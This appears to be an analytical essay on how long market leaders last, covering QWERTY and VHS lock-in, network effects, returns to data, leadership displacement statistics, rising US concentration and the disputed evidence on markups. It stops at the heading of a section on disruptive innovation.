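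Kay, who titled a 2013 article *Rerun the Tape of History and QWERTY Always Wins*, also tested whether the original layout was an accident. Neighbouring typebars on Sholes's machine were the most likely to jam, so a good layout gives them letters that rarely occur together. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) report how often letters on neighbouring bars occur together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. It happened 146 times with QWERTY and would have happened 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

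In 2011, Kay argued that similar evidence supported David and Arthur, because a temporary problem in the 1870s had permanently shaped the keyboard. By 2025, Galbraith and Kay were using it to reject the idea that QWERTY was an accident of history. The count undermines the claim that luck chose the layout, but it provides little evidence about whether people should have kept the layout once jamming was no longer a problem. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) had described this as the most common real case, in which people choose a technology for good reasons but too much already depends on it when conditions change.

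Laboratory evidence favours the sceptics of lock-in. In 2009 the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for experimental markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none, as Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts. But laboratory participants can switch within minutes, without giving up years of training.

A network effect entrenches a firm only if that firm can keep rivals out of the network, as Microsoft did for a long time with programs written for Windows. QWERTY's success did not give Remington lasting control of typewriters, because any competitor could copy the layout.

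### VHS and Betamax

The other standard example is the contest between two incompatible home video formats, Betamax and VHS. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, about a year before JVC launched VHS. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur once worked, describes Betamax as the technologically better format, which was long the usual view.

Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that the first Betamax cassettes held only one hour of recording, while VHS cassettes held two, enough for most films. The companies had shared patents, so the formats were technically similar, and any difference in picture quality was small. Many buyers could reasonably have preferred VHS for its longer recording time alone. VHS was outselling Betamax by 1978, well before film rental became a large business.

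Network effects probably did complete VHS's victory over Beta. As more households owned VHS machines, rental shops had less reason to stock Beta, and Sony itself began making VHS recorders in 1988. But Beta had the first installed base and a famous brand and still lost, so the case is good evidence that markets can tip but poor evidence that they tip towards whoever starts first.

### What would count as harmful lock-in

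Margolis and Liebowitz (1997), in *An Overview of Path Dependence*, observe that rational people often commit themselves to a course and invest accordingly. The persistence of an old choice is therefore not evidence of a mistake. In earlier work they had separated three degrees of path dependence, meaning the dependence of an outcome on past events:

- **First degree:** early choices fix the outcome, but nobody is worse off for it. Driving on the left or on the right is an example.
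- **Second degree:** people later regret the outcome, but could not have known better when they chose.
- **Third degree:** a better outcome was available, people could have known it, and the gain would have exceeded the cost of getting there.

Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure by this standard. The architects would qualify, because all 100 would gain from switching and only a lack of coordination stops them. If retraining cost each firm more than the new program was worth, keeping the old program would be efficient. On the present evidence, neither QWERTY nor VHS meets the standard.

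The standard is demanding, partly because it counts switching costs as a legitimate reason to stay, even if the leader created them. It is also a test for harm, so it doesn't show whether a firm's lead is secure. A firm is just as secure when customers stay because switching isn't worth it as when they stay by mistake.

### When markets do not tip

Network effects often fail to produce a single winner. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and multi-homing (using several competing products at once) among the ways to make products work together.

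Multi-homing makes entry much cheaper in the architecture example. A firm could use the new program for its own work and keep the old one for exchanging drawings. If the new program cost $150 instead of $200, the firm would get 500 + 990 − 350 = $1,140, which is $50 more than it gets now. The entrant could win its first customer with a discount of $50 instead of $790, and that customer wouldn't have to trust other firms to switch too. A converter would also make switching worthwhile if it preserved more than about 80 percent of the value of exchanging files.

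The European Commission predicted that Microsoft's media player would dominate its rivals. Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, calls the reasoning fundamentally flawed and notes that the prediction failed badly. It probably failed partly because people could install several players on the same computer.

Differences in what users need can also keep a market divided. Arthur cites two kinds of cotton-spinning machine, the ring and the mule, that shared the market until the 1920s. The ring was more efficient but could use only a narrow range of cotton grades, and manufacturers had access to different grades. Arthur also notes that two technologies may both survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually run out.

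Many networks are also local. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains from using the same track gauge as the lines it connects to. It gains little from matching the gauge on another continent. Suppose the 100 architects formed ten groups of ten, and firms exchanged drawings only within their own group. An entrant could then persuade one group at a time, and the leader's national market share would greatly overstate its protection.

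### Data feedback

A product can also improve with use because its maker learns from the data that users generate. The better product attracts more users, who generate more data. The users don't need to have any contact with each other, but the cycle works only if the firm can turn the data into improvements.

In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright modelled competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customer data. Learning across users, where one person's data improves the product for everyone, resembles a network effect. Learning within a user, where a service adapts to one person's habits, creates a switching cost because a rival would have to start again with that person. In their model, the leader's advantage depends on how much data each firm already has, what customers expect and how much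 each further batch of data helps.

Returns to data diminish for a basic statistical reason. The error in an estimated average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If 10,000 observations give an error of 1 percent, 100,000 give about 0.3 percent, so a leader with ten times its rival's data has an advantage of about 0.7 percentage points. If the rival has 10 million observations and the leader 100 million, the errors are about 0.03 and 0.01 percent, a difference few customers would notice.

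*The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), by Patrick Bajari and colleagues, found a similar pattern in Amazon's forecasts of weekly product sales. Forecasts for a product improved as its sales history grew longer, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Adding data on more products made almost no difference in most lines of merchandise. Data about one thing may therefore do little to help predict another, even when a firm has an enormous amount of it.

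Once a firm has a lot of data, more data helps mainly with rare cases. If a search query makes up one in ten million, a search engine with a billion queries has seen it about 100 times, and a rival with 100 million has seen it about ten times. The leader may answer it noticeably better, even if both learned the common queries long ago. In a 2020 article for managers, Hagiu and Wright similarly contrasted smart thermostats with driver-assistance systems. A thermostat can learn its owner's preferences within days, so a new supplier can soon match an old one. A driver-assistance system has to handle unusual situations on the road, so more data keeps improving it for much longer.

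## How long leaders last: statistics on market shares, rankings and displacement

Estimates of how long market leaders last vary widely. In 1983 *Advertising Age* looked at 25 American brands that had led their markets in 1923, including Kodak cameras and Gillette razors. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) reports that 19 were still first. At that rate, it would take about 150 years for half of them to lose the lead. But in the Tuck School of Business's *A Few Words On…Brand Leadership*, the marketing professor Peter Golder puts the expected duration of leadership in mature markets at only 11 to 16 years. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers count different markets and some data omit failed firms.

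### From a yearly rate to a lifetime

If a leader has the same chance *d* of losing its place every year, it can expect to last 1/*d* years. The half-life, which is the time it takes for half of a group of leaders to fall, is

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-d)}$$

| Yearly displacement rate | Expected tenure | Half-life | Still leading after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 69 years | 82% |
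| 2% | 50 years | 34 years | 67% |
| 5% | 20 years | 13.5 years | 36% |
| 10% | 10 years | 6.6 years | 12% |
| 20% | 5 years | 3.1 years | 1% |

According to Tuck School of Business' *For Fallen Brand Leaders, an Uphill Climb*, 95 percent of leading brands keep their lead from one year to the next. At that rate, half of them lose it in under 14 years. This half-life is shorter than the expected tenure because a few leaders last a very long time and pull up the average.

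Geroski and Toker used the same arithmetic in a 1996 study of leading firms in UK manufacturing. Lima and Resende (2020), in *Market Share and Leadership Instability in Antitrust Analysis*, explain that the study relied mainly on *p*, the chance that a firm drops out of its industry's top five. Expected tenure in the top five is 1/*p*. An immobility index, 1 − 2*p*, is 1 if no firm ever leaves and 0 if a firm is as likely to leave as to stay. Davies and Geroski (2000), in *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, studied over 200 leading UK firms between 1979 and 1986 and found that concentration was usually fairly stable even though market shares changed considerably.

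The formulas assume that all leaders face the same risk, which is unlikely. Suppose half of them have a 1 percent chance of falling each year and the other half have a 9 percent chance. The average risk is 5 percent at first, but 48 percent of the leaders are still leading after 20 years, compared with 36 percent if they had all faced a 5 percent risk. Most of the survivors come from the safer half, so the average risk among them is about 2 percent. A long reign is therefore some evidence that a particular leader is well protected, even when leaders in general are not.

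### How long luck alone would keep a leader on top

Economists can disagree about whether 20 years is a long time for a leader to last. Followers of the business historian Alfred Chandler thought leaders had superior capabilities that changed slowly, while followers of Schumpeter expected leaders to be displaced. In *Market Share Dynamics and the ‘Persistence of Leadership’ Debate*, Sutton (2004) complained that neither side had proposed a benchmark, and asked how long leaders would last if market shares drifted at random.

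His data covered the leading firms in 45 narrowly defined Japanese manufacturing industries, from beer to photocopiers, for about 23 years from the mid-1970s. He chose Japan partly because mergers there were rare. Only one merger involved leading firms in these industries during that period.

To calculate what chance would produce, Sutton needed to know how much market shares normally move. He found that the variance of the yearly change, a measure of its spread, was proportional to the share itself. Larger firms therefore have larger swings in percentage points, but smaller ones relative to their size. If a firm with 10 percent of the market typically gains or loses 1 point a year, a tenth of its share, a firm with 40 percent gains or loses 2 points, a twentieth of its share. Sutton's explanation is that a large firm experiences more shocks, each about as big as those to a small firm, and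 some of them cancel out.

This scaling relation simplifies the problem, because the square root of a firm's share then varies by about the same amount whatever its size. If the leader's share is *m*₁ and its closest rival's is *m*₂, the gap between them is

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{m_1} - \sqrt{m_2}}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}$$

where σ is the typical yearly change in the square root of a share in that industry. With only chance at work, *g* follows a random walk with a typical step of 1, and the rival takes the lead when *g* falls below zero.

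Suppose the leader has 36 percent of the market, the rival has 25 percent, and the rival's share typically moves by 1.5 points a year. Then σ is 0.15 and the gap is about 4.7. Someone who checked the shares once a year would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing the rival overtake within 20 years, and an even chance within about 60. The lead lasts this long even though the leader's only advantage is its head start.

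Sutton's actual leaders lasted somewhat longer than expected by chance. He took the top two firms in each industry in the fifth year of the data. After 15 years, the second had overtaken the first in 11 of the 45 industries, compared with an average of 14.7 in simulations. Nearly all of the difference arose after the first five years, which had nine overtakings, about as many as expected. The next ten years had only two, compared with the six or seven expected by chance. Sutton repeated the count from four starting dates, and for two of them the result fell outside the range that chance would normally produce.

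Sutton also used a test that does not depend on how volatile an industry is. In 18 industries, the top two firms drew level early enough to leave a useful period of later data, which he split in half. If the gap between the two firms followed a random walk from zero, it would have an even chance of returning to zero in the second half, so he expected another crossing in nine industries. He found five, and a result that low would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

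I think these results mostly fit a random walk. After 15 years, 34 leaders had never fallen behind their original closest rival, but about 30 would be expected to do so by chance. Sutton (2007), in the published article of the same title, concluded only that at least some industries had a bias towards longer leadership. Leadership may also have been unusually secure in Japan. Lima and Resende describe a study by Kato and Honjo of Japanese manufacturing from 1975 to 2002, which found more stable leadership in industries where the law permitted cartels.

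Most of the firms that overtook a leader were already in second place, and no firm from outside the original group of leading suppliers overtook one in any of the 45 industries.

### Pioneers and the missing failures

Many business researchers once believed that the first firm in a market usually kept a large advantage. Much of their evidence came from the PIMS database, in which each business described itself as "one of the pioneers", an early follower or a late entrant. The pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, and almost half of them led their markets. However, the database included only businesses that had survived, and 52 percent of them claimed to be pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

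Golder and Tellis searched hundreds of articles and books to identify the first firm to sell each product. Many of these sources were written while the market was still young, so they can help correct memory. In 1965, for example, a magazine called Howard Johnson's the "most fabulous success story in restaurant chains".

They had full results for 36 product categories:

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
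|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still first around 1990 | 11% | 53% |

Seventeen of the 36 pioneers had failed, meaning the brand was no longer sold in that category, and each counts as a market share of zero. Leaving them out raises the pioneers' average share from 10 to 19 percent. Survivor bias, the mistake of studying only those that lasted, therefore explains about half of the difference from the PIMS figure. Golder and Tellis think most of the rest comes from firms that wrongly regarded themselves as first. Apple, for example, had a reputation as the pioneer of personal computers, but MITS sold them earlier.

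The early leaders in the table are the firms that had the largest share when their market began to grow quickly. On average, they entered 13 years after the pioneer. Their share is almost the same as that of the supposed pioneers in PIMS, so Golder and Tellis suspect that the database confused the two groups. They attribute the early leaders' success to a willingness to commit large resources. The comparison is somewhat unfair to pioneers, because a firm must already have beaten its first competitors to count as an early leader but need only have made a sale to count as a pioneer.

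The sample is also not random, because Golder and Tellis studied only well-established product categories and deliberately included some with famous pioneers. The failure rate among all pioneers is probably higher, since many try to create markets that never take off.

### Ninety years of leading brands

Golder, Irwin and Mitra (2013), in *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence*, examined 125 categories of consumer products at seven dates between 1921 and 2010. Half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. This is equivalent to between about 5.6 and 1.3 percent of the remaining leaders losing their position each year. Leading brands of food and household supplies lasted longer than average, and leaders were substantially less likely to keep their position in recent eras.

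The same brand led at the start and end of 66 percent of the intervals between dates. This figure doesn't give an annual displacement rate, because the intervals ranged from five to 41 years. If a third of leaders are displaced over five years, the rate is about 8 percent a year, but over 41 years it is only about 1 percent. The method also misses any brand that lost the lead and regained it between two dates.

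Brief losses of first place are common. strategy+business' *The Battle to Retain Market Leadership* reports on the same researchers' quarterly data for 883 categories from 2003 to 2008. In those data, 1,004 former leaders regained first place within three quarters of losing it, but only 219 did so over the following 13 quarters. A study that checks the rankings often will therefore count many short interruptions as displacements. Over the longer intervals, a former leader returned to the top in 4 percent of cases.

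### Leading firms since 1970

Data on brands can be misleading if the question is about companies. In Golder and Tellis's data, Dreft was the first laundry detergent and Tide was the later leader, but Procter & Gamble made both.

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020) found in *Declining Industrial Dynamism* that displacement of firms from their industry's top four rose for several decades from 1970 and has fallen sharply since 2000. They attribute most of the decline to large firms' investment in their own software. James Bessen says in BU Today's *School of Law Expert Jim Bessen's New Book* that the chance of an industry's leading firm being displaced has halved in 25 years, which would roughly double a leader's expected tenure.

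Michel reports that turnover among the 100 largest firms followed the same pattern and reached lows last seen in the 1970s. Victor Manuel Bennett uses another measure of incumbents' persistence and also finds a turning point around 2000, after a decline from a peak in the mid-1980s. Because these findings agree, the result is less likely to come from counting only the top four firms.

The recent increase in persistence may be compatible with Golder, Irwin and Mitra's finding that leaders had become less secure, though the two seem to conflict. Their data ran from 1921 to 2010, so their recent eras include much of the period in which Bessen and colleagues also found rising displacement. They also looked only at who held first place, and only in consumer goods.

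Rankings by profit suggest much more turnover. The Financial Times' *Superstar companies also feel the threat of disruption* describes a McKinsey Global Institute report in which about half of the top tenth of companies dropped out of that group in every business cycle, and 40 percent of those fell to the bottom tenth. The report ranked firms by total profit after the cost of capital. A very large company can fall from the top of that ranking to the bottom in a bad year while keeping most of its customers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often firms lose their markets.

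### Profits and gradual erosion

Economists following Dennis Mueller have studied whether unusually high profits disappear over time. A common approach is to compare a firm's profit rate with the average and estimate how much of the difference carries over to the next year:

$$x_t = a + \lambda x_{t-1}$$

Here *x* is the firm's profit rate minus the average, λ is the fraction that carries over from one year to the next and *a* is a permanent advantage. Suppose *a* is 2 and λ is 0.5. A firm that starts 12 percentage points above average will be 8 points above it after one year and 6 after two, and competition will eventually reduce the gap to 4 points, where it will stay.

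Lima and Resende summarise this literature as finding that profit differences typically persist in the long run. Here too, researchers must decide what counts as persistent, and Sutton notes that Mueller openly called his own conclusion a subjective judgement. Lasting profits also don't require market leadership, since a small firm in a protected niche can earn them.

Kakhbod and colleagues used patents to measure how exposed US public firms were to rivals' innovations from 1997 to 2019. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a decline in profit growth of about 11 percent after one year and 29 percent after five, and with a decline in market share. They distinguish between innovations that make a firm's products less attractive and those that raise its costs, for instance because rivals with better methods compete for the same specialist workers.

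Across whole industries, they found that creative destruction was not linked to later productivity growth, but was linked to a wider gap between the firms that grew and those that shrank. Their measure misses trade secrets, unpatented business models and inventions by firms that are neither listed nor patenting. That is a serious gap for this question, because a young challenger may be secretive, unlisted and without patents.

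### Whether technology industries are different

Most of the older evidence suggests that technology leaders lose their lead sooner than leaders in other industries. In Golder and Tellis's data, 67 percent of pioneers in durable goods failed, compared with 28 percent in nondurable goods, which they suggest is because technology changes faster in durable goods. Golder expects leaders in technology products to last less than the 11 to 16 years he gives for mature markets. Kato and Honjo found that Japanese leaders were more likely to lose their position in growing industries and in those that spent heavily on research.

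But Sutton's cases show how much technology industries differ. Japanese cash registers went from electromechanical to electronic machines and then to computer networks, and market shares swung widely as one firm after another gained a technical advantage. Pocket calculators also changed quickly, but the top two firms both increased their research and widened their lead over the other firms. In photocopiers, the third-largest firm caught up with the leader through innovation, and the two then shared first place for 15 years.

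How quickly rivals copy new products may affect market shares more than how quickly new products appear. Margarine makers introduced scores of new varieties, but rivals copied every success so quickly that shares hardly moved. When Asahi introduced a dry beer in the 1980s, its competitors were slow to respond, and Asahi rose from fourth place to second. Sutton doubted that an outside observer could have predicted such differences, because they depended partly on what each firm believed about its rivals' plans.

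### Market boundaries and mergers

A narrow market definition produces more leaders and can hide the loss that matters most, the disappearance of the market itself. Golder, Irwin and Mitra dropped products whose popularity had collapsed, such as typewriters and fountain pens. Even if they included typewriters, most studies would not count a company as displaced if it kept first place until nobody bought them. Sutton's data have the same problem. The leading seller of colour film in Japan had a very stable share through the 1990s, shortly before digital cameras destroyed most of the market.

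Golder and Tellis warn of the opposite danger in studies of pioneers. If researchers are free to divide a market into small enough segments, they can describe almost any leader as the pioneer of its own segment, and no evidence could count against the theory.

Mergers can change a ranking even if no customers switch firms. Suppose three firms have 30, 20 and 15 percent of a market. If the second buys the third, it becomes the leader with 35 percent. If the first buys the second instead, it has 50 percent and a much safer lead, but a displacement study would record this as ordinary survival. Any merger between two of the top four firms moves the fifth-largest firm into the top four, whether or not that firm has improved.

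Michel reports that acquisitions by top-four firms peaked in the mid-1990s and then levelled off at about 0.6 per firm a year, so they do not explain the fall in displacement since 2000. But a count of deals treats buying a small supplier the same as buying the one startup that might have replaced the leader.

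## Rising concentration since 1980 and the dispute over superstar firms

Large firms account for a bigger share of the US economy than they did in 1980. Economists disagree about the cause, and the cause affects how secure today's leaders are. A leader that grew because it was more efficient can lose its place to an even more efficient firm, so it should not last as long as one that grew because rivals can no longer copy or challenge it.

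### How much concentration has risen

In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) used the US Economic Census, a five-yearly survey of business establishments, to measure the four largest firms' share of sales in each of 676 industries. The industries belong to six sectors that cover about 80 percent of employment. Between 1982 and 2012, the average share rose by about 14 percentage points in retail, 6 in manufacturing, and between 4 and 5 in services and wholesale trade. In services, the four largest firms had only about 14 percent of sales on average over the period, far below the 60 percent that marks a tight oligopoly.

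Other counts of the same kind differ. ITIF's *Monopoly Myths* (2020) reports Simcha Barkai's calculation that the average four-firm share rose from 30.6 to 35.9 percent between 1997 and 2012. *No, Monopoly Has Not Grown* (Atkinson and Lage de Sousa, 2021) found a rise of only 1 point between 2002 and 2017. The choice of years probably explains part of the gap. Both reports were written for ITIF, a policy institute, and Atkinson and Lage de Sousa oppose a radical overhaul of antitrust law.

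The increase also began long before 1980. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) digitised a century of tables from the US tax authority and found that the largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of all corporate assets in 1931 and 97 percent in 2018. The share of the top 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent.

We can learn little about market leaders from these figures because the top 1 percent is a very large group. It grew from about 4,600 firms in 1930 to about 58,000 in 2010, as the number of US corporations rose from 463,000 to 5.8 million. An industry could have hundreds of strong competitors and still count as highly concentrated on this measure. Kwon and colleagues also report that the 100 largest manufacturers, a much smaller group, held around 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50 percent by the 1970s. They do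 not treat any of these numbers as a measure of market power, and they found no long-run trend in profitability.

### National industries and the markets customers use

National concentration can rise while customers get more choice. Suppose ten towns of equal size each have one independent pharmacy. A chain then opens a branch in every town and takes half the sales. The national Herfindahl index rises from 1,000 to 2,750, but the index in each town falls from 10,000 to 5,000.

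Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that local concentration in the US fell as national concentration rose. Autor and colleagues point out that many of the local sales figures in that study's database were estimates rather than reports from the businesses. Census data on retail sales by product show that local concentration rose between 1992 and 2012, but less than national concentration did. The national increase therefore overstates the change that shoppers experienced, but it is unclear whether local markets in general became more or less concentrated.

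Lanier Benkard, Ali Yurukoglu and Anthony Lee Zhang raised a similar problem about products. Official industry codes group firms by what they do, so one code can cover goods that no customer would substitute for each other. If a dominant paint maker starts selling varnish, varnish buyers gain a choice, but the paint maker's share of the combined coatings industry rises. Kwon and colleagues accept that concentration may be falling in markets for particular products or places as large firms expand into more of them.

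The census data complicate this account a little. In 1982 the largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average, and by 2012 it operated in fewer than nine. If large firms entered more markets, they probably did so mainly by adding products and locations within their main lines of business.

Imports also distort the census figures, which count only sales by establishments in the United States. Four domestic producers can appear to control an industry where foreign firms supply half the goods. Up to 2007, manufacturing industries with faster growth in Chinese imports tended to become more concentrated in these figures, though some of them may have faced more competition than before. This problem hardly affects retail, where the four-firm share rose most.

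### The dispute over markups

Some economists prefer to measure market power by the markup, the ratio of a firm's price to its marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. This avoids having to define a market, but company accounts do not report marginal cost. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated it indirectly:

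$$\text{markup} = \theta \times \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{cost of goods sold}}$$

Here θ is the percentage by which output grows when a firm uses 1 percent more of its variable inputs, such as materials and production labour. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million, spends $68 million on these inputs and has a θ of 0.85. Using 1 percent more of these inputs would cost $0.68 million and yield goods worth $0.85 million at current prices. The firm's price is therefore 1.25 times its marginal cost.

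De Loecker and colleagues applied the method to listed US companies and found that the average markup, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. The median markup did not change. About a third of the increase in the average came from firms raising their markups, and most of the rest came from sales moving to firms whose markups were already high. Overhead costs also grew, from 15 to 21 percent of total costs, but not by enough to offset the higher markups, and the average profit rate rose from about 1 to 8 percent of sales.

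The result became a leading piece of evidence that competition had weakened, but much of it now looks doubtful. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment also titled *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original code had dropped 27 percent of the observations without the article saying so. Most of these came from companies that did not separately report selling and administrative expenses, a figure the markup formula does not need. At times, these companies included Ford, Delta and UPS.

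With those companies restored, nearly all of the increase came from finance and insurance. The method works badly there because the data count a lender's interest income as sales but usually leave its interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. For example, the estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267 percent in 2011 to 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to only about 1.35 by 2016.

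De Loecker and co-authors replied that unusual drug companies caused the new result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got much the same answer. In their corrected data, existing firms' markups fell on average, the opposite of the original finding, but sales still moved towards firms with high markups.

Census data do not clearly show whether markups have risen. For manufacturing, Autor and colleagues found that the average markup rose about 17 percent between 1982 and 2012 using a simple accounting method, and about 50 percent using a method close to De Loecker's. Ren and Zhang (2025), in *Price Markups or Wage Markdowns?*, found that price markups were stable and that employers' power to hold down wages nearly doubled. They also found lower markups at larger firms, whereas Autor and colleagues found higher ones. Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues (2025),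 in *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups*, consider the evidence for rising markups far from settled.

Baker and Scott Morton still defend the view that market power has grown, in answer to sceptical reviews including Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*. They argue that several kinds of study, each with different weaknesses, reach the same conclusion. That argument is weaker now that one of the best-known studies supports only a small increase outside finance. Even a large increase would not show that leading firms had become harder to displace, since Bessen and colleagues found that higher markups were associated with more displacement.

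### Better firms or weaker competition

Autor and colleagues call the most productive firms in an industry superstar firms. They hypothesise that some change, such as globalisation or easier price comparison online, has moved sales towards these firms. Concentration can then rise because competition has become tougher.

Suppose an efficient shoe shop spends 10 cents of every dollar of sales on wages, and a less efficient one spends 20 cents. When few customers compare prices, the shops split the market evenly and wages are 15 percent of total sales. Once most customers compare prices, the efficient shop gets 80 percent of the market and wages fall to 12 percent. Labour's share of income has fallen even though neither shop has changed its pay or its methods.

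The US data fit this account. The fall in labour's share came largely from sales moving between firms rather than from a decline at the typical firm. Industries with larger increases in concentration also had faster growth in patents and output per worker, which would be surprising if their leaders had stopped facing competition. However, these links are weak. In manufacturing, the correlation between growth in the four-firm share and growth in output per worker was 0.13, so growth in concentration accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in output-per-worker growth. The correlation was about 0.06 when productivity growth was adjusted for capital, energy and materials.

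If sales were moving to much more productive firms, productivity across the economy should have grown faster. Instead, according to Peters (2024), in *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism*, growth in US output per hour fell from 2.3 percent a year between 1947 and 2005 to 1.3 percent afterwards. Autor and colleagues raise the possibility that superstars are only slightly better than their rivals, and that a small advantage now wins a much larger share of sales. That would make a lead less secure, because a rival would need only a small improvement to take those sales back.

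Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon blame weaker domestic competition, especially lax antitrust enforcement. According to De Loecker and colleagues' summary of Gutiérrez and Philippon's work, the decline in competition led firms to invest less, and industry leaders cut back especially on intangible assets such as software and know-how. Those cuts are hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders pulled ahead by innovating more.

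The main objection rests on evidence from Europe, where antitrust authorities were stricter. Philippon and co-authors reported that European concentration had fallen, but OECD researchers traced that result to a commercial database with incomplete coverage. Using fuller records, they found that the largest tenth of firms increased their share of sales by 2 percentage points in manufacturing and 3 in services between 2001 and 2012. Autor and colleagues also cite studies that found little systematic link between rising concentration and higher prices. Enforcement may still matter a great deal in particular industries, and they mention US healthcare as a possible example.

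### Slower copying and private software

Another explanation is that followers have become slower to learn from leaders, which economists call a decline in knowledge diffusion. Its best-known proponents are Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates. Peters gives two possible reasons: the leaders' technology may have become too advanced for other firms to adopt, and leaders may take out patents mainly to block rivals.

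Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found that the productivity of leading firms in 24 countries grew strongly between 2001 and 2013, while the gap between them and other firms widened. Autor and colleagues looked for slower diffusion in patent records. If other inventors learn about a new technology quickly, more of the citations to its patent should come in the first five years. In industries where the share of citations from those years was 10 percentage points lower, concentration rose by an extra 3.3 points. The finding supports the theory, but concentration could instead be slowing diffusion, because inventors may have less reason to build on patents in an industry that one firm already dominates.

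Software is a plausible reason copying has become harder. Bessen, in *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation*, estimates that firms, mainly large ones, spend about $240 billion a year on systems for their own use. Walmart's software, for example, tracks more than 100,000 items per store and adjusts stock as demand changes. A competitor can buy some of the components, but it would also need the data and a workforce organised around the system. Bessen reports that after 2000, firms at a given level of productivity grew only half as fast as similar firms in the 1980s and 1990s. He also reports that smaller productive firms grew more slowly in industries where the leaders invested heavily in such software.

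Software also brings economies of scale, because a chain that has paid for a program can use it in every shop at once. *The Adoption of Non-Rival Inputs and Firm Scope* (Jiang and Rubinton, 2024), a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, models this effect. Custom software grew from 2 percent of US business investment in 1980 to over 9 percent in 2023. In the model, the fall in the cost of custom software since the late 1980s produces about 20 percent of the observed rise in the sales share of the top 1 percent of firms.

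Most of the rise therefore has other causes. If every firm in the model uses custom software, however, cheaper software reduces concentration. This implies that large firms benefit because many small ones cannot justify the expense at all. Cloud services may reverse some of this, because they let a startup rent computing systems that it could not afford to build. Amazon created the first cloud service by opening its internal systems to paying customers.

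### What the timing rules out

The century-long data provide a test of these explanations because concentration did not rise in every sector at the same time. The table uses data from Kwon and colleagues to show the percentage of each sector's corporate assets held by its largest 1 percent of corporations.

| | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 67 | 70 | 85 | 91 | 95 |
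| Mining | 54 | 59 | 78 | 89 | 93 |
| Services | 46 | 46 | 57 | 80 | 87 |
| Retail and wholesale | 49 | 44 | 54 | 74 | 86 |

Weaker enforcement since 1980 cannot explain why the manufacturing figure rose by 15 points between the 1950s and the 1970s, after Congress extended merger law in 1950. It also doesn't easily explain why the figure later rose much faster in retail and services than in manufacturing, since the same antitrust laws applied to all three. Private software cannot explain the early rise in manufacturing either, but it fits the later rise in retail and services.

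A broader explanation, that new technology favours large firms, covers both periods. Chicago Booth reports that concentration tended to rise in industries as they put a larger share of their investment into research and information technology, and that this pattern fits the data better than changes in regulation or globalisation. Mass production would have favoured large manufacturers first, and computers would have favoured large retailers and service firms later. The evidence still rests on matching dates, and Kwon, Zimmermann and Ma caution in their summary of *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* that causes are hard to establish.

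### Whether the same firms stay on top

Autor and colleagues found that concentration rose from 1982, but that firms in an industry's top four also became more likely to be displaced until about 2000. Both happened in retail in the 1990s, when Walmart overtook the established leaders, Sears and Kmart, leaving the industry more concentrated than before.

Since 2000, leaders have become harder to displace while concentration has continued to rise. Autor and colleagues looked at the 500 largest listed US firms by sales. In 2000, 66 percent of them had also been in the top 500 five years earlier, and in 2015, 82 percent had. The yearly chance of dropping out fell from about 8 percent to 4 percent, which would lengthen the expected stay from about 13 years to 26. This is only indirect evidence about market leaders, because a firm can lose first place in its market and remain in the top 500, or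 leave the list because another company bought it. But it agrees with the fall in displacement from the top four.

Bessen's figures for banking show that leaders can become more secure without controlling most of a market. A top-four bank's chance of falling out of the top four within four years dropped from 14.9 percent in the 1990s to 10.1 percent in the 2010s, or from about 4 to 2.6 percent a year. Over roughly the same period, the four largest banks' market share grew only from 14 to 20 percent. Bessen thinks the leaders became more secure partly because large banks made it hard for customers to transfer their data to newer financial technology firms.

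The superstar hypothesis does not by itself predict this change. If customers readily move to the best firm, the leader could change every few years, and Autor and colleagues acknowledge that one dominant firm could quickly replace another. Slower diffusion and private software explain the change more directly, because both make a leader's advantage harder to copy. A decline in new firms may also have contributed. According to Peters, startups fell from 13 percent of US firms in 1980 to 8 percent in 2018, partly because population growth slowed. Even so, nearly one in five of the 500 largest firms in 2015 had not been among the 500 largest in 2010.

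## Disruptive innovation theory and the attempts to test it

A firm with money, good engineers and loyal customers can lose its market to a product it could have made itself. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) argued that good management is often the cause, because managers who listen to their best customers neglect products those customers do not yet want.

### Christensen's four claims

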